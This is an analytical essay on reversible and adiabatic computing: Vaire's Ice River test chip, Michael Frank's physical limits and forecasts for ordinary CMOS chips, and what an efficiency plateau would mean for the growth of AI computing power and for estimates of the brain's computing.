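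The chip handles data at 500 megahertz, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in the trade publication EE Times. Vaire measured an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for the adder. The factor is the power a conventional driver would dissipate by switching the voltage abruptly, divided by the power the resonator dissipates, so a factor of 1 means no saving. Quantum Zeitgeist also says the chip reclaims 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would waste. That can't be right, because no circuit can recover more energy than it received.

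| Test | Factor | Energy used, compared with conventional driving | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | 1.41 | 71% | 29% |
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 56% | 44% |
| Simulated target | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The adder's figure matches the saving of about 30% that Science News reported from a test in August 2025. The adder measurement is more informative than the capacitor array measurement, because an array of capacitors does no logic. Both measurements include the resonator's own losses, which the 2LAL simulations left out.

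The comparison may still overstate the chip's advantage. An adder built for reversible logic usually needs more transistors than an ordinary one, and the baseline was that same adder driven conventionally, not the best conventional adder. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and technology chief, told Clarke that the logic was "intentionally kept relatively simple and unoptimized" because the company had put more effort into the resonator. The second chip was to concentrate on the logic and aim for competitive power, performance and area. Until Vaire publishes a comparison with the best conventional design, the 29% is evidence that the energy recovery works, but not that a customer would save electricity.

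Ice River also loses far more than kT per operation. The recovery factors are ratios and don't give the energy per operation, but Frank's 2017 talk allows a rough estimate. He put the energy of a typical point in a circuit at tens of thousands of kT and expected it to level off at about 1,000 eV, or 40,000 kT. At 1,000 eV, a saving of 29% leaves a loss of about 710 eV, which is about 700 times the noise limit and 40,000 times Landauer's limit. The chip would have to recover 99.9% of the energy to reach the noise limit and more than 99.998% to go below Landauer's.

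Independent confirmation has been slow. In May 2025, Vaire was saying that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that month that nobody outside the company had verified the results, although test kits were on their way to customers and academic laboratories. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026), Peddie still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. In November 2026, the news page of Vaire's website listed items up to September and mentioned neither a second chip nor an outside test.

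Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the result was "quite exciting" but that the technology "will take a long time to become more mainstream", partly because adiabatic computing is slow. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told the magazine that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but he also said, "They have a challenge ahead of them." His praise carries a little less weight than an outsider's because he has written research with Frank.

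### Leakage, resonators and coils

In his 2005 position paper, Frank called ordinary transistors "fundamentally too resistive and leaky" for reversible computing and asked for better switches. Vaire is using ordinary transistors anyway, because factories can already make them.

Frank and Shukla work out what this choice costs. Let τᵣ be the time a wire takes to charge through a transistor that is on, and τₑ the much longer time in which its charge leaks away through one that is off. If the circuit changes the voltage over a time t, resistance wastes a fraction of the signal energy of about τᵣ/t, and leakage wastes about t/τₑ. Leaving aside constants that depend on the design, the total is smallest when t is √(τᵣτₑ), and the fraction lost is then

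2√(τᵣ/τₑ).

If leakage is a million times slower than charging, the lowest possible loss is 0.2% of the signal energy, reached when the voltage change lasts 1,000 times the charging time. This minimum falls only with the square root of the leakage, so reducing it tenfold requires transistors that leak a hundred times less, and the circuit must also run at a tenth of the speed. Frank and Shukla see no fundamental limit to how far leakage can fall.

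An adiabatic circuit must never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while a current is flowing through it. The resonator therefore has to supply a voltage that rises, stays flat while the transistors switch, falls, and stays flat again. A simple resonator produces a smooth wave with no flat parts. By 2005 Frank's group in Florida had made a first micromechanical resonator with roughly the right waveform, but it wasn't ready for testing. Sandia was still developing such resonators in 2021. Ice River uses a design that Frank patented in 2023.

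The chip must then deliver this waveform to every gate. Ordinary chips use amplifiers to keep their clock signals sharp, but amplifiers would waste the energy that the resonator is meant to save. Ice River instead uses plain wiring, which weakens and distorts the waveform over long distances. Vaire plans to double the frequency to 1 gigahertz, which will make the waveform harder to deliver. In his 2017 talk, Frank named the power lost in distributing such signals as a problem with all existing adiabatic schemes.

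An electrical resonator also needs a component to store energy between cycles, usually a coil of wire called an inductor. The coil's resistance wastes some of that energy every cycle. The whole system can't recover more energy than the coil returns, however good the logic becomes, so inductor loss is a fundamental limitation of the conventional approach. One remedy is the kinetic inductor, which stores energy in the motion of the charge carriers and fits much more of it into a small space. Kinetic inductors are usually superconducting, so they have to be kept very cold.

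For most computers, the energy used for refrigeration would cancel much of the benefit of running reversible circuits cold. The control circuits of some quantum computers are a promising exception because they already operate at very low temperatures. Conventional circuits would need refrigeration there too, so every joule that reversible logic saves on the chip also reduces the energy needed for cooling. Reversible logic may therefore find its first practical use in a small, specialised market.

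A fully superconducting computer would also avoid the leakage problem. In the interview, Frank pointed to work on reversible superconducting logic by Vasili Semenov and others, but said it wasn't yet clear whether it could replace CMOS. Frank and Shukla describe a later family, the reversible quantum flux parametron, which represents bits by currents in superconducting loops. The loops trap magnetic flux so well that τₑ is effectively infinite. But the devices are larger than transistors, cost more to make and must be kept cold, and an outside supply still drives every step.

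### The missing quantum model

In their paper, Frank and Shukla lay foundations for the realistic quantum model of a coasting computer that Frank found missing in 2014, but they don't supply the model itself. They describe each logical state as a set of quantum states that the surroundings can't easily disturb, and each operation as a transfer from one set to another. They then show that Landauer's limit, and the way reversible logic avoids it, still hold in this more modern theory.

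They don't derive the least energy that a reversible operation must lose when it has to finish within a given time. They call this a key figure of merit and outline a plan for finding it, but say that "much work remains". Without it, nobody can say in general how fast a reversible computer could run at a given energy loss. In one proposed technology, which stores bits in the positions of single electrons, calculations by Craig Lent's group suggest that the loss can fall exponentially as the operation slows, instead of halving each time the duration doubles. If this holds for real devices, they could need to slow down much less than adiabatic CMOS to reduce their energy loss.

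Frank has also changed his approach to keeping the parts synchronized. In the interview, he suggested using a quantum effect. In his 2017 talk, he explained that the classic billiard-ball design fails because signals must arrive at exactly the same moment, and small timing errors grow exponentially as the signals interact. He proposed instead that signals arrive one at a time, with a gap between them, and that each device respond to whichever comes next. Timing errors then grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Frank and Shukla include a superconducting version of this idea in their survey of possible technologies, but describe it as less developed than the others.

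## When ordinary chips might stop improving, and what that means for AI

A computer's performance is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power:

operations per second = operations per joule × joules per second.

Frank began his 2005 paper with this identity. Something always limits a machine's power, such as a battery, a cooling system or a budget, and a machine at that limit can do more only by getting more out of each joule. If efficiency stops rising, performance can grow only as fast as the power supplied.

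In 2014 Frank told MIRI, without giving a date, that the efficiency of ordinary chips "will level off", and that most applications had no more than "a modest amount" of progress left without reversible computing. He said any other irreversible technology would be at best 10 to 100 times more efficient than the limits of CMOS. The dates he gave on other occasions don't agree.

### Frank's forecasts

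In March 2004 Frank told the computer magazine Digit that ordinary chips were about 100,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. If past trends continued, he said, they would reach it in about 25 years. A year later he wrote that improvement would stop by about 2015, at least for individual devices. The dates are far apart because he measured from different starting points to different limits, but both fit the same rate of progress, a doubling every 18 months.

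| | 2004 forecast | 2005 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at the time | 69,000 kT per operation | 10,000 kT per signal |
| Limit | 0.69 kT (Landauer's limit) | 100 kT (noise limit) |
| Room for improvement | 100,000-fold | 100-fold |
| Doublings needed | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Date, doubling every 18 months | 2029 | 2015 |
| Date, doubling every 2.7 years | 2049 | 2023 |

The 2005 forecast fits Frank's theory better, because his case against ordinary chips rests mostly on the noise limit. If he had used a noise limit of 40 kT in 2004, the same starting point and rate would have given a date of about 2020.

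The last row uses a more realistic rate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that efficiency doubled every 18 months from 1946 to 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that. Frank was therefore extrapolating a trend that had already slowed. He told Digit he didn't know whether the industry could keep up its pace for 25 years.

Frank's later dates were less precise. In an October 2005 talk, he called reversible computing the only way out "after the next decade or two". In his 2017 article, he described a growing consensus that semiconductor scaling had "maybe 10 years or so, at best" left, or until about 2027.

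### What happened to the chips

Frank correctly predicted in 2005 that chip voltage couldn't fall much below 1 volt, because transistors would no longer turn off properly. In 2023, Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.7 volts. The drop from 1 volt roughly halved the energy per bit, compared with a 25-fold cut from earlier voltage reductions.

But chips didn't hit the noise limit in 2015, and they still haven't. Progress slowed long before thermal noise could have stopped it. According to Ho and colleagues, switching a gate in a modern processor takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 24,000 kT. Frank's 10,000 kT was for the smallest signals of 2005, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

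In his 2005 forecast, Frank also allowed that hardware designed for particular applications might gain another factor of 100. This matters for AI because AI chips are that kind of hardware. That gain and the 100-fold gain he expected from devices would together make a 10,000-fold improvement.

In another of his 2005 papers, which Ho and colleagues cite, Frank estimated that the technology of that year could perform at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. For a rough comparison, the H100, which Nvidia released for AI in 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 90 billion 64-bit operations. That is nine times Frank's ceiling for 2005 at equal precision, or 140 times if the saving from shorter numbers counts. Real chips in 2005 fell short of that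 ceiling, so the actual improvement has been larger. Frank's date was wrong, but the progress of AI chips is no evidence against the size of the gains he allowed for.

The 2017 forecast has about a year left, and AI chips show no sign that they will soon stop improving. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the company's A100 did in 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. But Frank was writing about the shrinking of transistors, and on that he looks closer to right. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. Those changes would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by only about 40%.

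### DeBenedictis's forecast

Later in 2014, Muehlhauser asked DeBenedictis for numbers in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*. DeBenedictis was then at Sandia and had worked on the industry's roadmap since 2005. He agreed with Frank about the physics but thought it was an incomplete account. He said wires account for 75–90% of the energy used in a real chip, and estimated that a logic operation uses about 50,000 kT with the wires included.

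He expected this to level off near 10,000 kT within ten years, and then to fall to about 2,000 kT by 2030 if a new approach, possibly adiabatic circuits, arrived in time. That would be a 25-fold improvement, while people used to Moore's law would expect about 1,000-fold over the same period. He didn't expect wide use of reversible computing by 2030.

Frank's forecast of a plateau was good. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and draws 700 watts. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which Ho and colleagues consider typical, each switch uses about 12,000 kT of energy, including the energy used in the wires. A gate contains several transistors, so an operation probably uses a few times more energy than Frank predicted.

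DeBenedictis was much more hopeful about AI. He thought specialised machines could save most of the energy, because a supercomputer quickly fetches 64-bit numbers from distant memory, while a synapse works slowly, imprecisely and locally. He suggested "a GPU with special data types and data layout", which fairly describes today's AI chips. He thought such machines could improve 1,000-fold or more by 2030, from 181 million operations per second per dollar of hardware to 181 billion.

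The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 33 billion operations a second per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has since grown by 49% a year. At that rate, AI chips will pass DeBenedictis's figure around the end of 2027. This comparison favors AI chips because it compares 16-bit operations on a bare chip with 64-bit operations on a complete supercomputer, though the use of shorter numbers was part of his prediction.

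DeBenedictis and Frank disagree because they count operations differently. Frank's limit applies to each bit operation, while DeBenedictis expected each useful result to need fewer bit operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a recent example in which capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Such savings can postpone the effect of Frank's limit for a long time, but nobody can keep removing operations from a calculation forever.

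### How far CMOS could still go

Ho and colleagues made the most careful estimate of how much ordinary chips can still improve. They estimated the energy an ideal ordinary processor would need for one 4-bit arithmetic operation.

The first is the energy needed to switch transistors. Because of the noise limit, a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 7 to 240 kT. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

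The second is the energy for charging wires, which is

capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × V².

Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years, but the authors allow for a tenfold reduction. They consider average wire lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Leakage turned out to be small enough to ignore.

They then drew random values from all these ranges many times and added up the energy each time. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations, or about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. With 300 switches per operation, that is about 170 kT for each switch and its wiring. This is only a few times Frank's noise limit, so the estimate supports his view of where ordinary chips must end up. (Frank was among the people the authors thank for comments.)

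One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The typical result also depends on advances that the industry isn't planning. With the roadmap's values for 2037 and 300 wires per operation, the wire formula gives an improvement of only about 11-fold. The estimate excludes reversible and adiabatic designs, analog chips, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

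*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) implies that chips would use up a 207-fold gain in about 16 years, or by 2038 counting from the H100's release in 2022. Epoch AI still quoted 40% in November 2026, but in the same sentence gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The comparison of the B200 with the A100 fits the lower figure better. At 29%, the gain would last about 21 years, until 2043.

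The pace of improvement may also fall. Part of the past improvement came from shortening the numbers AI chips work with from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shorten them further. A reasonable central guess is that ordinary chips will stop improving in the late 2030s or early 2040s, but this could happen a decade sooner if the roadmap is right about wires and voltage.

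### Where AI's computing power has come from

Efficiency has so far accounted for the smaller share of the growth in AI computing. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that capacity into computing power, measured in H100 chips.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
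|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 |

Computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Electricity use grew 9.5-fold, and efficiency grew by the remaining factor of 1.8, or about 34% a year. On a logarithmic scale, four-fifths of the growth came from running more hardware on more electricity. The split is approximate because Epoch AI had to assume which chips OpenAI was using.

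The pattern is similar for single data centres. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven. On those figures, about 70% of the growth in computing power came from using more electrical power. The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, even though the power needed for each AI task was falling rapidly.

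If chips had stopped improving at the end of 2023, OpenAI would have needed 3.4 gigawatts instead of 1.9 to reach the same computing power. So if efficiency stopped improving, AI's growth would be slower and more expensive, but it would continue as long as companies could keep adding electrical power.

AI data centres can't keep increasing their power use at the present rate for long. Their worldwide capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that their power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Thirteen more doublings by 2038 would bring the total to about 250,000 gigawatts, many times the world's electricity supply. Money will probably run short sooner. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies are using most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would mean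 more than doubling an annual investment of about $1 trillion. The growth in power use will therefore slow well before chips reach the CMOS limit. Once it slows, AI's computing power will depend mainly on efficiency, and the levelling-off Frank described would matter far more than it does now.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites are approaching 1 gigawatt. About 40% of the power in an AI data centre goes to the main chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the rest goes to cooling and other equipment. If that share stays the same, the CMOS limit allows the following:

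| Hardware in a 1-gigawatt site | 16-bit operations per second | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of 2026 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 million |
| Ordinary chips at the estimated CMOS limit | 1.2 × 10²³ | 120 million |
| Reversible chips, ten times more efficient again | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 billion |

The step from the first row to the second is about 80-fold instead of 207-fold, mainly because chips have already improved since the H100. The 80-fold figure is rough because the first row describes an actual site and the second comes from a formula.

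The tenfold gain in the last row is an illustration, not a forecast, and no existing reversible chip comes close to it. It would also take 100 times as many devices. An adiabatic circuit has to run at a tenth of the speed to use a tenth of the energy per operation, and the site would be doing ten times as many operations.

### Many slow devices

Frank thought AI was especially well suited to this trade. He told Digit in 2004 that AI programs can divide their work among huge numbers of devices, so that no single device has to be fast. His example was the brain, whose neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and yet together perform, by his estimate, about 10¹⁸ synaptic operations a second. (The magazine has him giving the brain "1 billion billion synapses", but his total fits a million billion.)

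Frank was right that AI work can be split well across many chips, as the size of today's data centres shows. Some of it still has to be done in sequence. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so slower chips would make its users wait longer.

Cost is the bigger difficulty. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. Halving the energy per operation by running at half speed would save $1,500 but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work. Cooling and other equipment might double the electricity bill, but the saving would still be only $3,000.

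Two things could change this. The price of an H100 includes a large profit for the seller, and Ho and colleagues say that power costs are becoming comparable to manufacturing costs. Also, where a company can't get a bigger grid connection at any reasonable price, efficiency is worth much more than the electricity it saves. Reversible chips would make economic sense for AI only if the devices were very cheap or power were very scarce.

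### A bound on the brain's computing

Landauer's limit can also help AI forecasters estimate how much computing power would be enough to match a human brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed this question with Frank for the foundation's study. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank thought it reasonable to use the limit to calculate the maximum number of bits the brain could be erasing.

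The notes don't include the sum, but it is short. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The real number is probably far lower. Frank pointed out that most signalling in the brain is highly dissipative, and he saw no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology. If his 2004 estimate of 10¹⁸ synaptic operations a second is right, each one uses about 5,000 kT of energy.

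Frank cautioned that some slow chemical processes near equilibrium might compute while dissipating less than kT per step, in which case the bound would not cover them, though he guessed that their effect would be small. He also doubted that floating-point operations were the right unit and thought logic operations might be better. He said he wasn't a neuroscientist and was reluctant to estimate what it would take to replicate the brain's abilities.

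Even with these cautions, the bound is informative because it is not very high by current standards. An arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers involves hundreds of bit operations, but even if each bit the brain erased counted as a whole 16-bit operation, the brain would have less than five times the computing power of Colossus 2. If Frank's assumptions hold, a shortage of raw operations is probably not what separates the largest data centres from a single human brain, though the brain has the great advantage of needing only 20 watts.

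### Heat and the size of a machine

Over the very long term, the case for reversible computing depends on how a computer's surface and volume scale. Heat has to leave through the surface, which grows more slowly than the volume as the machine gets larger. Before co-founding Vaire, Earley worked out the implications in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), which builds on an earlier result of Frank's.

Suppose a spherical machine has radius R, and each square metre of its surface can release only a limited amount of heat per second. Each irreversible operation generates a minimum amount of heat, so the number of operations per second can grow only in proportion to the surface area, or R². In a large enough machine, only a volume equal to that of an outer shell can compute, and the rest has to sit idle or serve as memory.

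A reversible machine can fill its whole volume with working devices by slowing them down. If each runs at a rate f, the heat per operation is proportional to f, so a machine of volume V produces heat in proportion to V × f². The surface area A limits that heat, which means f can be at most proportional to √(A/V). The total rate of computing, V × f, is then proportional to

√(A × V), or R^(5/2).

Making the machine ten times wider therefore increases an irreversible computer's speed 100-fold and a reversible one's about 316-fold, with each reversible device running at about a third of its former speed. Earley proves that no computer at a realistic temperature can scale better than the reversible one. Speed could grow in proportion to volume, 1,000-fold in this example, only at absolute zero. The reversible computer's advantage disappears at sizes below about a nanometre and around the size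 of the visible universe, where gravity sets the limit.

Her result describes how speed grows with size, but not how large a machine must be before the reversible version is worth building. Today's data centres are spread over wide, flat sites, with coolant running past every chip, and they usually run out of grid power before they run out of surface for releasing heat. This limit matters more inside a stack of chips, where each added layer produces more heat but adds almost no surface for it to escape through.
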